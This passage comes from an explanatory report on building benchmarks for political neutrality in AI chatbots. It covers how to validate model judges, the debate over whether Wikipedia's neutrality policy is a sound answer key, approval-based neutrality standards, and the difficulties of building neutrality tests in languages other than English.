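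A check of a model judge against human scores can easily leave out the hard answers by accident. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), the author scored answers about abortion by hand twice, on a scale of 0 to 10, then dropped 15 answers whose two scores differed by at least two points and four others that seemed doubtful. This makes the human scores more consistent, but it removes some of the answers a judge is most likely to get wrong. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) instead sampled 100 answers from the condition in which its three model judges agreed least. The judges' average score correlated with people's ratings at 0.63, a less flattering result but a better indication of how they handle difficult cases.

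The builder should also report how often the judge calls neutral text slanted and how often it calls slanted text neutral. Suppose two judges are each right 90% of the time on a test set that is half neutral and half slanted, and both then score a chatbot that gives neutral answers 70% of the time.

| | Neutral answers passed | Slanted answers passed | Score given to the chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
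| Lenient judge | 98% | 18% | 74% |
| Strict judge | 82% | 2% | 58% |

The scores differ by 16 points although the judges are equally accurate. If the builder knows both rates, the true share can be recovered:

true share = (score − slanted passed) / (neutral passed − slanted passed)

For the lenient judge this is (0.74 − 0.18) / (0.98 − 0.18) = 0.70, and the result is the same for the strict judge. The correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the chatbot's answers as on the human-labelled sample, which is another reason to draw the sample from those answers.

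Using judges from several model families guards against one model's habits and a model's preference for its own writing. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat different countries in international conflicts, used Claude Opus 4.5 as its main judge and tested no other Anthropic model. It then had GLM-4.7, from a different developer, rescore every pair of answers, and two people rated 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. The human ratings are essential because models that learned from the same text can agree and all be wrong. If the judges disagree as much as they did over the two encyclopedias, the builder should report each judge's score separately, since an average would depend mainly on which judges were chosen.

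Finally, the builder should reword the judge's prompt and score a sample again. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of model judges in general, combining several changes to the judging procedure raised Claude Sonnet 4's kappa from 0.36 to 0.52. For neutrality, the obvious things to vary are the line about slight violations, the order of the rules and any examples. If rewording the prompt reverses the ranking of two chatbots, the benchmark cannot show which is more neutral. The builder should choose the final wording using one set of human-labelled answers, measure the judge's accuracy with that wording on another set, and repeat the check whenever the developer updates the judge.

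## Whether Wikipedia's judgement is a sound standard

A benchmark that uses editors' decisions as its answer key inherits any slant in those decisions. If editors quickly removed the word "controversial" from articles on left-wing politicians but tended to leave it in articles on right-wing ones, a test built from their corrections would label the word as bias mainly when it described the left. A model that flagged it in both cases would lose points for being consistent. Checking the sentence pairs by hand wouldn't reveal the slant, because each correction is reasonable on its own. The example is invented, but critics have long accused Wikipedia of this sort of uneven treatment.

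### The critics' case

Rozado (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, tried to measure political bias in Wikipedia for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank. He took 1,628 political terms, mostly from existing lists to avoid picking convenient ones. They include the names of US presidents, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices, Western prime ministers, journalists and news outlets. He sampled up to 200 paragraphs mentioning each term from an October 2022 copy of English Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then labelled each paragraph's sentiment towards the person or organisation as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1).

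In most groups, the right-leaning names had more negative scores on average. Rozado calls the tendency mild to moderate. The articles also linked right-leaning terms more often with anger and disgust, and left-leaning terms more often with joy. He found no meaningful difference for British members of parliament or US think tanks. These exceptions are some evidence against the idea that the scores differed only because GPT-3.5 was biased against the right, although it may have had less information about British politicians.

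Rozado also found that OpenAI's word embeddings, the numbers its models use to represent words, share some of these associations with Wikipedia's text. He cannot rule out a common cause, but Wikipedia is a likely source because OpenAI has trained models on it. A model that has absorbed Wikipedia's slant could do well on a test with the same slant, and no one could detect the slant from its score.

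Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, objects to the policy itself. In *Even Claude finds bias throughout Wikipedia*, Sanger (2026) argues that the rules on "undue weight", "false balance" and "fringe theories" amount to giving up on neutrality. He suggests that "the establishment point of view" would be a more honest name for the policy. In an earlier essay, he questions whether a policy limited to "significant views" in "reliable sources" keeps the original policy's idea of neutrality.

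His argument is strongest when read as describing a circular process. Editors decide which sources are reliable. If most editors share an outlook, they may judge the sources that challenge it unreliable. The views in those sources then count as fringe because no source judged reliable supports them, and an article that leaves them out passes as neutral. Nothing in this process would reveal the bias, and a benchmark that took its sources from Wikipedia would not reveal it either.

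In July 2026, Sanger had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 choose ten "culture war" topics, read the opening of the main Wikipedia article on each, and pick the two most clearly biased statements in it. He repeated this with a different set of topics, for 20 articles in all. One complaint is that the opening on abortion-rights movements says they seek to support women, while the opening on anti-abortion movements mentions only what they oppose. Another is that Wikipedia defines white privilege as something that exists but political correctness as "a term". A third is that the article on intelligent design, the claim that life shows signs of a designer, calls it pseudoscientific in the first sentence.

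The experiment can't show how common such statements are. Claude was prompted to find two biased statements per article, which encouraged it to report two whether or not they were there. It rejected five other articles, including those on gun control and critical race theory, so a negative result was possible, but those articles were replaced with others. Model judges also tend to mistake a fair report of a heated dispute for bias. The individual examples are better evidence than the total, because anyone can check them against the articles.

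### What the replies answer

Johnson and colleagues' October 2025 guide cites neither critic, but its advice is relevant to both. Most of the team work for the Wikimedia Foundation, so they have an interest in the outcome.

Their warning that sentiment is not tone is a good answer to Rozado. If an article reports a senator's fraud conviction in flat, factual language, the sentiment towards the senator is still negative. Rozado anticipates a related objection, that right-wing figures may say more negative things, which articles then report. He replies that researchers dispute whether conservatives are more negative, and that he told the model to label how the text treated the person. That instruction deals with articles that quote an angry speech, but a factual report of a conviction would still be labelled negative. His result therefore doesn't show whether editors broke the rules on tone.

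The reply that neutrality is relative to reliable sources is only a partial answer. Johnson and colleagues distinguish bias that comes from publishers from bias that editors add by choosing among them. Editors can also add bias through their wording. These invented sentiment scores show how the three could combine:

| Text | Left-leaning figures | Right-leaning figures | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
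| All published coverage | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| The sources that articles cite | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.12 |
| The articles | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.15 |

Publishers account for 0.05 of the total gap of 0.15, the editors' choice of sources for 0.07 and the editors' wording for 0.03. Rozado measured only the last row. Johnson and colleagues suggest comparing articles with the sources they cite, which would isolate the 0.03 due to wording.

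Sanger's complaint is mainly about the 0.07. To measure it, someone has to decide what belongs in "all published coverage". If that includes only publications that editors consider reliable, the measurement leaves out much of the effect of their choice of sources. If it includes every partisan website, a careful choice of sources will look like bias. The policy can't settle what to include, because the dispute is over how editors apply the policy.

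Critics also object to "source blacklists", a phrase quoted in The Week's *Wikipedia*. Johnson and colleagues reply that English Wikipedia's list of frequently disputed sources summarises past discussions and does not impose inflexible rulings. They cite a finding that only 23% of articles cite any source on the list. But a blacklist works by keeping sources out, so a count of citations is weak evidence of its effect. Editors' judgements clearly matter, whatever the list's formal status, since Johnson and colleagues also report that a source typically stays in an article for about a third as long once editors judge it unreliable.

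Johnson and colleagues also say that no neutral body of text exists to compare Wikipedia with. Many other online encyclopedias began as copies of Wikipedia or, like Conservapedia, deliberately adopt another point of view, so a difference from them proves little. This is a sound reason not to expect a neutral encyclopedia to show equal sentiment towards both parties. But if no neutral corpus exists, a benchmark can't present Wikipedia's articles as one either.

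Some of Sanger's examples don't need an outside corpus, because they compare one Wikipedia article with another. If the two openings on abortion are as Claude described them, the second omits a significant view, since reliable sources record why people oppose abortion. Another opening says that a movement "has been linked to" disinformation without naming who made the link. These look like failures to follow the policy, so a benchmark builder can treat them as wrong labels and correct them.

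The complaint about intelligent design is different, because Wikipedia's policy requires editors to state settled facts plainly. Claude also objected that the opening on the Lost Cause, a romanticised account of the Confederacy, called it a pseudohistorical myth, though Claude accepted that the scholarship behind this was strong. Relabelling items will not resolve such objections, which require a different standard.

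### Measuring slant with the vocabulary of Congress

Greenstein and Zhu (2012), in *Collective Intelligence and Neutral Point of View*, measured political vocabulary instead of sentiment. They adapted a method that Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro had devised for newspapers:

1. Take 1,000 phrases that distinguish Democrats from Republicans in the 2005 record of Congress. Democrats favoured "civil rights" and "trade deficit", and Republicans "illegal immigration" and "economic growth".
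2. Estimate how strongly each phrase is associated with one party.
3. Use the phrases in an article to calculate its slant. A negative score leans Democratic and a positive one Republican.
4. Ignore the sign to get the size of the bias.

A score of zero means that the two parties' phrases balance out. An article that gives its sources due weight may still score as slanted if those sources mostly share one party's vocabulary.

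The measure also misses most articles. Of the 70,668 articles on US politics that Greenstein and Zhu found, only 28,382 (40%) contained any of the phrases. Of those, 41% contained just one, so a single mention of civil rights could decide the score of a mayor's biography. Greenstein told Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012) that, according to follow-up studies, an article without the phrases is probably neutral. Such an article may well be free of party language, but the method cannot detect whether it leaves out an important view.

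The average slant of the measured articles was −0.53 in 2002, −0.18 in 2003 and −0.07 in 2010, although the earliest figure is noisy. The average size of the slant, regardless of direction, fell less, from 0.55 to 0.21. By 2010 many articles still had a slant, but Democratic and Republican slants largely cancelled out. In *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), Greenstein and Zhu attribute the overall change mainly to new articles with the opposite slant. Of 12,902 articles with a measurable slant in both their first and last versions, only 9% changed sides. An encyclopedia can therefore be close to the political middle on average even if many of its articles would make poor reference texts for a benchmark.

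In a later study, *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, Greenstein and Zhu (2018) compared 3,918 pairs of articles on the same political subjects from Wikipedia and the expert-written *Encyclopædia Britannica*, as they stood in June 2012. Both encyclopedias leaned Democratic, Wikipedia slightly more so, and Wikipedia's articles were also more biased, whichever party they favoured. The difference in slant was statistically significant in only four of 23 subject categories. Wikipedia leaned further towards the Democrats on civil rights, corporations and government, and further towards the Republicans on immigration.

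Much of the difference in bias was due to length, since Wikipedia's articles averaged 4,113 words and Britannica's 1,778. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly less biased. The gap between the two also shrank as Wikipedia's articles received more revisions. The comparison is fairer than one between unrelated texts because the articles are matched by subject, but it can't detect a slant that both encyclopedias share. The data are more than 14 years old, and the phrases are older, so they are weak evidence about the articles that Sanger criticised.

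### Editors with opposing views

Wikipedia relies on editors to correct one another, and several studies suggest that they do. *Ideological Segregation among Online Collaborators* (Greenstein, Gu and Zhu, 2016) found that people tend to edit political articles whose slant is opposite to their own, and that their contributions become less extreme with experience.

The same researchers' *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd* (2021) attributes 80–90% of the moderation in content to changes in who takes part, as the more biased contributors edit less, and the remaining 10–20% to people moderating their views. The team inferred those views from the wording that people added or removed. Johnson and colleagues note that nobody has checked these inferences against what editors say they believe.

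Defenders of Wikipedia can reasonably take this as evidence that the process works, but it doesn't refute Sanger. If the people who stop editing come mostly from one side, articles will settle near the middle of the remaining editors' views. Those articles may be less extreme than when they started and still differ from the balance in reliable sources.

Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, examined more than 230,000 pages on politics, social issues and science. Politically mixed groups of editors produced better articles and, according to Johnson and colleagues' summary, had more constructive debates. To learn about editors' politics, the team surveyed 500 of them and received 118 replies, so the respondents may not be typical. The team measured article quality by Wikipedia's own ratings, which cover much more than neutrality.

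A benchmark builder could use these findings to choose reference articles that many people with opposing views have edited. That would probably reduce one-sidedness, but few articles get so much attention. The Wikipedia articles in the Britannica comparison had an average of 1,924 revisions and were still biased.

### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval, which needs neither editors nor a list of reliable sources. Under this standard, an answer to a controversial question is neutral if the same share of people on each side approve of it and that share is as large as possible.

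If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' levels of approval, choosing an answer takes two steps:

1. Discard any answer that another one beats with one side without doing worse with the other.
2. Of those that remain, choose the one with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

The first step matters because an answer that everybody dislikes would otherwise count as perfectly neutral.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 20 disputed US issues, including abortion and gun control. They had 7,434 people rate answers without knowing which model had written them. The "balanced" answers gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

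| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues. On average, people rated it only 0.06 lower than an answer that took their own side. On abortion, though, conservatives' approval fell by 26%.

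Stray describes the standard as a quantitative version of Wikipedia's policy, but it relies on people's approval instead of reliable sources. Stray and colleagues would include a position if enough people hold it, even if its support in published work is weak. This avoids arguments over which sources are reliable, but an answer can win approval by being vague about the evidence.

### A question on which the two standards differ

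On the death penalty, the two standards would probably favour similar answers, because both positions have many supporters and serious published arguments. They can favour different answers when a policy question, such as whether biology classes should teach intelligent design alongside evolution, depends on a factual one.

| Answer | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
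| A. Declines to discuss it | 35% | 35% | 0 points |
| B. Gives both sides equal space and says people disagree about whether intelligent design is science | 68% | 66% | 2 points |
| C. Says that biologists overwhelmingly reject it as science, then gives both sides' reasons for and against teaching it | 45% | 80% | 35 points |
| D. Gives only the case against teaching it | 15% | 82% | 67 points |

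Answer A has no gap, but both sides prefer B, so the first step removes A. Of the remaining answers, B has by far the smallest gap, so it is the neutral answer under maximum equal approval.

Under Wikipedia's policy, the best answer is C, because it states the science plainly and still reports the disagreement over policy. B presents settled science as opinion, and D leaves out the supporters' reasons, which are a significant view on what schools should teach. Sanger might say that C takes the establishment's side, while a biologist might say that B misleads the reader.

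Stray and colleagues limited their study to questions of values, and expect people to mark down misleading arguments. If opponents' approval of B fell to 30%, its gap would be 38 points and C would win. The researchers leave to future work whether people would react that strongly. The result could also change with the country surveyed, while the scientific sources would stay the same.

### What a benchmark may claim

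A test built from corrections, tags or ratings is easiest to defend as a measure of agreement with the decisions of a particular Wikipedia's editors over a stated period. Measuring that agreement is still useful, particularly for a tool meant to help those editors, and the test does so even if the critics are right about the editors' politics.

A claim to measure compliance with the neutrality policy is stronger, because editors sometimes break their own rules. To support it, people have to check the answer key against the policy and, for due weight, against the sources. They should also look for uneven treatment, for example by counting how often the corrections remove praise or criticism of politicians from each party. A large difference would show which corrections to examine, but it wouldn't prove that the key is slanted, since one party's articles may attract more fans or more enemies.

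A test based only on Wikipedia's judgement cannot establish neutrality in a wider sense. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that complete political neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, and that developers should aim for approximations. A benchmark builder could measure how much the choice of approximation matters by scoring the same answers against the sources that Wikipedia's editors accept, against a broader set that includes outlets critics say Wikipedia wrongly excludes, and by the approval of people on each side. If one model beats another on all three, the dispute over Wikipedia doesn't affect that comparison. If the order changes, the builder should report each result separately and name its standard, instead of averaging them into a single neutrality score.

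## Building neutrality tests in languages other than English

Most of the corrections, tags and ratings behind these tests come from editors of English Wikipedia, and most research also focuses on that edition. Wikipedia had 342 language versions in 2025, according to the University of Technology Sydney article *Wikipedia is built on a "neutral point of view"* (2025). Johnson and colleagues put the number with a formal neutrality policy at 126, or 37%. They counted editions that have a page corresponding to English Wikipedia's policy page, regardless of the page's length or quality, so the count leaves out editions whose editors expect neutral writing but have never written the rule down.

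### Rules, enforcement, sources and editors

Neutrality was often the first policy of a new Wikipedia, but Risker writes that documentation fell behind as the number of projects grew. Many small editions had no policy text, or only a link to another edition's, often the English policy, which had become long and complex. Leaders of small communities told a working group that they lacked both the time and the experience to write their own core policies.

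In June 2026 the group proposed a short global standard that any edition could link to. It requires articles to be "impartial and objective" and to reflect the range of knowledge in reliable published sources. It doesn't mention proportion or the line between fact and opinion, so a test built on the five English principles would apply rules that an edition with only the global standard never adopted. Testing against the global standard instead would suit every edition, but annotators would have to decide for themselves what "impartial" means and would probably disagree.

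A common text would not produce the same decisions either, because each community enforces its own rules. The editor ToBeFree objected to the proposal, arguing that consensus often turns into a vote and that votes come out differently in different Wikipedias. *Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026) cites a more serious case, Croatian Wikipedia, where a small group of administrators held enough power to sustain nationalist rewriting of history. The Serbian edition, in a very similar language but with power more widely spread, had no comparable distortions.

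Access to sources also varies. Johnson and colleagues note that some communities have plenty of open research and news in their own language, across a range of viewpoints, while others have very little. This matters most for due weight. Suppose a dispute over a dam has 40 reliable sources in English and three in the local language, and all three local sources report the government's case. A test maker who counts only local sources will mark down an answer that gives the dam's opponents much space. The policy's definition refers to reliable sources without limiting them to one language, so counting sources in both languages is easier to defend. But local editors may not be able to read the English ones.

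A small edition also has fewer people to notice a slanted sentence or reverse a bad correction, so each recorded decision is more likely to reflect one person's view.

### Multilingual sets of corrected sentences

In 2019, Aleksandrova, Lareau and Ménard published an early multilingual dataset covering Bulgarian, French and English. They compared the last version of an article that carried a neutrality tag with the first version without it, and collected the sentences that editors had removed or rewritten.

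mWNC, a newer dataset that supplies the neutralising task in *WETBench*, extends the Wiki Neutrality Corpus to Portuguese and Vietnamese. The researchers found edits in much the same way, by searching edit summaries, and took the search terms for each language from that Wikipedia edition's own policy page. They used only edits made before ChatGPT's release, to exclude chatbot-written text. They also trained small language models to tell the biased versions from the corrected ones, a task in which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

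| Part of mWNC | Neutrality-related revisions | Pairs kept | Accuracy of the trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English sentences | 2,333,143 | 286,626 | 73% |
| Portuguese sentences | 31,506 | 7,877 | 63% |
| Vietnamese sentences | 13,800 | 1,185 | 58% |
| English paragraphs | – | 4,671 | 58% |

The usual filters would have left only a few hundred Vietnamese pairs, so the researchers also accepted slightly smaller changes, revisions in two places, and revisions to several sentences. Relaxing the filters further added noise without improving the trained model. They collected paragraph pairs only in English because the other two editions had too few neutrality edits. In each paragraph pair, an editor had changed three adjacent sentences.

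Because of the relaxed rules, the English and Vietnamese sets differ in more than language. A model may do worse in Vietnamese because it handles the language less well or because the set contains a different mix of edits. Researchers comparing the two should apply the relaxed rules to English too and draw 1,185 pairs from the result.

The Vietnamese score of 58% may be partly due to the small training set and to some labels that depend on knowledge of history. One Vietnamese sentence calls Cristiano Ronaldo the best footballer in the world, a slant that a model can learn to recognise from the wording. Another called the eighth-century general Sử Tư Minh "nghịch tặc" ("rebel") until an editor changed it, and whether that word is slanted depends on what historians call him. The score on English paragraphs was also 58%, with about four times as many examples, so the result doesn't show that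 Vietnamese is unusually hard for models.

The same trained models then scored GPT-4o mini's rewrites. With five examples in its instructions, GPT-4o mini produced Vietnamese rewrites that the model classified as neutral 84% of the time. This is very weak evidence that the rewrites were neutral, because the model is right 58% of the time. Similarity to the editors' wording is also hard to compare across languages. The rewrites had a BLEU score of 0.55 in all three languages, but Vietnamese puts spaces between syllables, so a program that splits text at spaces counts syllables in Vietnamese and words in English.

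A set that is too small for training can still make a good test. If all 1,185 Vietnamese pairs were used to test an already trained model, its accuracy on the 2,370 sentences would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. Checking every pair by hand would also take much less work than it took the WIKIBIAS annotators, who labelled 4,099 pairs.

### Testing Tone Check in new languages

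The Wikimedia Foundation has run into the same shortage with Tone Check, a feature that warns newcomers when their text sounds promotional or biased. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public task tracker, one aim is to reduce how often new editors publish such text. The developers need a test in each language before they can offer the feature there, though Tone Check itself isn't a benchmark.

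Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Request* lists 17 supported languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Latvian, Persian, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. Phabricator's *Determine language support for Tone Check (v1)* gives the criteria for choosing the first languages. The model had to be precise enough for volunteers to find it useful, newcomers had to publish promotional text often enough for it to matter, and the data had to be easy to obtain, which favours large Wikipedia editions.

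Volunteers first reviewed the model in English, French, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Invite volunteers to review Peacock language model (v1)* called for at least three reviewers per language, and ideally five or more, to judge edits from the previous 12 months. The team gave priority to languages that could cause technical trouble. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, and Turkish uses one word where English uses several. Filtering rules that count changed words, like those used to build the English corpora, therefore need adjusting for each language.

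For the test data, the team searched edit summaries for signs of a neutrality problem. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *FY2024-25 Q4 Goal* (2025), the team didn't use maintenance tags because most of them apply to whole articles, while Tone Check judges much shorter passages. For comparison, the team looked for edits of similar size that experienced editors had made to the same articles. The Norwegian search terms, recorded on Wikimedia Phabricator, include the words for "advertising" and "objectivity" and the names of the policies on neutrality, autobiographies and living people. An edit that cites the policy on living people may have removed an unsourced claim or a private detail, so even a well-chosen list collects some edits unrelated to tone.

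A second round covered 15 languages, with a target of 150 edits each, half of them flagged by the model. The first search had produced only 31 positive examples out of 469 in Arabic and 12 out of 29 in Latvian. Reviewers then found Hebrew and Romanian samples that only added references, and Arabic samples that only added category labels. The cleaning program should have removed these but missed them in those languages. Volunteers reported further problems in Dutch, German, Latvian and Polish, and the team concluded that its method did not guarantee that the edited text had a tone problem, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q1 FY2025-26 Goal* (2025).

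For Dutch and German, the team replaced the samples with material from the model's own training and validation data. These examples were cleaner, but they contaminated the test, so a good result in those two languages would be weaker evidence than one in Latvian or Polish. The team had no such data for Latvian and Polish, so it searched again.

These task records give the model's average confidence when it flagged an edit, which ranged from 0.58 in Latvian to 0.82 in Italian. They don't give its accuracy in each language, and a model can assign high confidence to wrong predictions. The averages also don't describe ordinary edits, because the team had picked confident predictions where it could.

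The samples are also small for measuring precision, which depends only on the edits that the model flags. If volunteers agree with 80% of 75 flagged edits, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. With the 45 flagged edits in the cleaned Latvian set, it is about 12 points. The request for further languages specifies about 1,000 labelled samples in each. If the model flagged half of those, the margin would fall to about 3.5 points.

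According to the same request, a separate test for each edition checks both whether the model understands the language and whether it can apply that edition's own rules on biased wording. The request also states that this approach will favour editions with detailed policies and organised records of biased text. Small editions without either are therefore likely to wait longest for the feature.

### What filtering removes from a small edition

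Filtering by quality shrinks any test, but English Wikipedia is large enough that many articles remain. Cherokee Wikipedia has about 1,100 pages, and only eight articles would pass if its editors gave Good or Featured status to the same share as English editors do. Hindi Wikipedia had 163,000 articles in 2023, compared with 6.8 million in English, but Das and colleagues note that it has no fixed set of quality grades. They instead used an automatic quality score that works across languages. Of the 21,340 biographies that existed in both languages, 17,226 (81%) scored lower in Hindi than in English.

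A Wikipedia edition can have many articles but few neutrality edits. English Wikipedia has roughly five and a half times as many articles as Vietnamese Wikipedia, but the mWNC search found 169 times as many neutrality-related revisions in English. This is partly because programs created many of the Vietnamese articles and few people have edited them since.

Tatariya and colleagues measured how common such pages are. They applied three filters, one after another, to every Wikipedia except the English one:

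1. Remove text in a script that the language does not use.
2. Remove articles whose text is identical to another article's.
3. Remove near-duplicates, meaning articles whose text overlaps by more than 85% with another's.

Together, the filters removed 29.4% of all articles but only 11.7% of the text, because most of the discarded pages were short. Nearly all of the loss came from the third step, which removed 28.3% of articles.

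| Edition | Articles before filtering | Share removed | Filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cebuano | 6.1 million | 80% | Near-duplicates |
| Vietnamese | 1.3 million | 58% | Near-duplicates |
| Swedish | 2.6 million | 47% | Near-duplicates |
| Dutch | 2.1 million | 35% | Near-duplicates |
| Yorùbá | 33,819 | Almost 60% | Identical text |

Many of the Yorùbá pages contained only one word, the heading for references. In Dagbani, a language of Ghana, 48 pages on different municipalities had the same text. These pages aren't slanted, but they make poor neutral examples because a model could score well by recognising the template, even if it can't judge a disputed claim.

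A test builder should apply the third filter, which removes near-duplicate articles, before collecting corrections. An editor who corrects a slanted phrase usually leaves the rest of the article alone, so the versions before and after the correction overlap by far more than 85%. If the filter runs on a collection of these versions, it will delete one version from each pair.

These filters miss most machine translation. The first catches passages left in English, such as most of the Assamese article on Alexander Fleming, but only in languages that don't use the Latin script. It doesn't catch fully translated text. More than two million articles have come from Wikipedia's translation tool, according to a Wikimedia post that Johnson and colleagues cite. Such an article may be well written, but any slant in it may come from the original. A test that treats it as evidence of local judgement may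 be measuring agreement with English editors.

Size alone is a poor guide to a Wikipedia edition's quality. Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four tiers by how much text survived the filters. The top tier included the editions of 113 languages among those with the least digital text. Arabic, which has far more, was in the second tier, and Swedish and Vietnamese were in the third. Top-tier editions have few duplicates and little stray text, but their articles could still be one-sided. Test builders can therefore use the tiers to choose where to look for material, but not to label articles for neutrality.

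### Whether one answer key fits every language

If Wikipedia editors in every language reached the same balance on a subject, a test builder could write one answer key and translate it. Xia and Gomez-Zara tested part of this idea in August 2026, using articles from 20 language editions on 2,542 battles in 158 wars since 1900. They excluded wars whose opponents shared an official language so that they could match each language to one side.

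The researchers machine-translated all 16,058 articles into English, sending the English ones through Spanish and back so that every text had been translated. A program then found who did what to whom in each sentence and scored the verb for power and agency. In "Jack trapped Alice", Jack has more of both than Alice. For each battle, the researchers compared the average scores of a language's own side with those of its enemy.

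| Editions | How they described their own side compared with the enemy |
| --- | --- |
| Japanese, Hebrew | More power and more agency |
| Russian | More power and agency, and more positive sentiment |
| English | More agency |
| Arabic, Ukrainian, Vietnamese | Less power and less agency |
| The other 13 | No significant difference |

The Russian articles often recorded medals, including posthumous ones for bravery. The Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese articles often described resistance that ended in failure. None of the editions treated its allies significantly differently from its enemies, so the effect seems to depend on a community's own part in the fighting.

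These gaps aren't direct evidence of bias, because armies that win do more of the capturing and defeating. Japan was on the winning side in 61% of its battles, while the Arabic-speaking side won 31%. Across the 20 languages, the correlation between winning and the power gap was 0.95. Some differences remained after the researchers controlled for battle results and editing patterns. The power gap was 0.34 points larger in Japanese than in English and 0.26 points smaller in Arabic, on a scale where each verb scores −1, 0 or 1. The method still can't show whether either edition departed from its sources.

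Communities that had not taken part in a war gave similar accounts of it, with similarity scores of 0.7 to 0.9 out of 1. Xia and Gomez-Zara suggest that editors could consult these communities' editions when writing about their own country's wars. A benchmark builder could do the same when choosing reference articles. The similarity scores come from a different calculation, based on which people and groups appear together, so they aren't directly comparable with the gaps. Uninvolved editions may also agree because their editors translated the same English article.

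Language models' answers also change with the language of the question. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) took 30 issues from American news about China and 30 from Chinese news about the United States. It combined these with 100 writing requests, such as a letter to one's boss about the issue, in three framings and two languages, for 36,000 prompts. Four models responded to every prompt, and a fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the stance of each response. The table gives the results for the China-related issues and combines the "only" and "mostly" labels on each side. Refusals make up the rest.

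| Model | Prompt language | In favour | Neutral | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | English | 11.2% | 54.0% | 33.4% |
| | Chinese | 31.3% | 49.9% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | English | 11.9% | 46.9% | 39.7% |
| | Chinese | 22.0% | 43.8% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | English | 16.1% | 49.4% | 34.1% |
| | Chinese | 38.0% | 43.4% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 3 | English | 12.8% | 58.4% | 27.1% |
| | Chinese | 39.0% | 44.9% | 10.8% |

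All four models were more favourable in Chinese, and the two Chinese models shifted the most. On US-related issues, DeepSeek's share of "against" answers rose from 19.2% in English to 30.2% in Chinese, while GPT-4o mini's fell slightly. Overall, the prompt's language mattered somewhat more than the model's country of origin. Language mattered more on many China-related issues, while origin mattered more on most US-related ones. All four models are now well behind the best, so current models may shift by different amounts.

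A critical answer may be critical only because the sources are, as could be the case for Chinese cyber-espionage, one of the issues. But the sources on a subject are the same whatever language the question is in, so if a model's balance of views reverses between languages, at least one of the two answers probably gives some view the wrong weight.

A single answer key for all languages is more reasonable for due weight than for tone. Test builders can use the same list of significant views and supporting sources across languages, provided that people from several communities help choose the sources. They need a separate key for tone in each language because loaded wording differs between languages.

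### Four ways to build the test

| Method | Main advantage | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translate an English test | Every language gets the same items | Translation can remove or add bias |
| Mine local edits | The labels come from local editors | Small editions have too few edits |
| Commission local editors | The items suit the language and its disputes | It is slow, and the editors may share an outlook |
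| Compare editions of one article | It reveals missing views | It doesn't show which edition is right |

Translation is the cheapest method, but it can make labels wrong. A French translator could render "claimed" as "affirmer", which suggests much less doubt, or as "prétendre", which suggests more. Turkish possessives don't mark gender, so translating a sentence about a programmer and "his career" removes the assumption that the programmer is a man, and the biased and corrected versions might become identical. A translated test will also miss forms of bias that English lacks, such as the doubt that the Turkish hearsay ending *-miş* can suggest.

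Careful human translation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Lim and Röttger translated their prompts by hand and checked that the meanings matched, but "Chinese foreign influence campaigns" was still among the issues on which three of the four models changed most. The English phrase usually implies manipulation. If the Chinese phrase sounds milder, part of the shift comes from the question's wording. Test builders should have native speakers label the translated items without seeing the English labels, then drop or relabel any items whose labels differ.

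If text is neutralised before it is translated, the last check for neutrality should use the translation, because a neutral English sentence may acquire a loaded word in translation. Das and colleagues had a model neutralise sentences in English and then machine-translated the result into Hindi. They tested the neutralising step on English sentences, while their scores for the Hindi text covered qualities such as readability and how informative it is.

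Mining local edits avoids translation and records what local editors object to. It works for Portuguese and, with looser rules, works marginally for Vietnamese. It would probably produce almost no examples for a Wikipedia with a thousand pages. If a faction controls an edition, as in the Croatian case, the answer key will reflect that faction's bias.

Commissioned items can cover disputes that matter locally and have never come up in English. The work required depends on the task. At the pace of the writers in Google's project on contested questions, 100 neutral answers would take 33 to 67 hours per language, or 670 to 1,330 hours for 20 languages, not counting review. Finding suitable people may be harder than paying them, because small communities have few experienced editors and those few may agree with one another. For a war or a border dispute, the builder should recruit from both sides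 and from an uninvolved community.

Comparing editions is the best of these methods for finding omissions. In *WikiGap*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that shows readers of English Wikipedia facts that appear only in the French, Russian or Chinese edition. They argue that people wrongly assume English Wikipedia contains everything the others do. Bilingual editors often consult English Wikipedia when deciding what belongs in their own edition, which spreads its omissions to other languages. In one of their examples, only Russian Wikipedia mentioned Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, in connection with the war in Ukraine.

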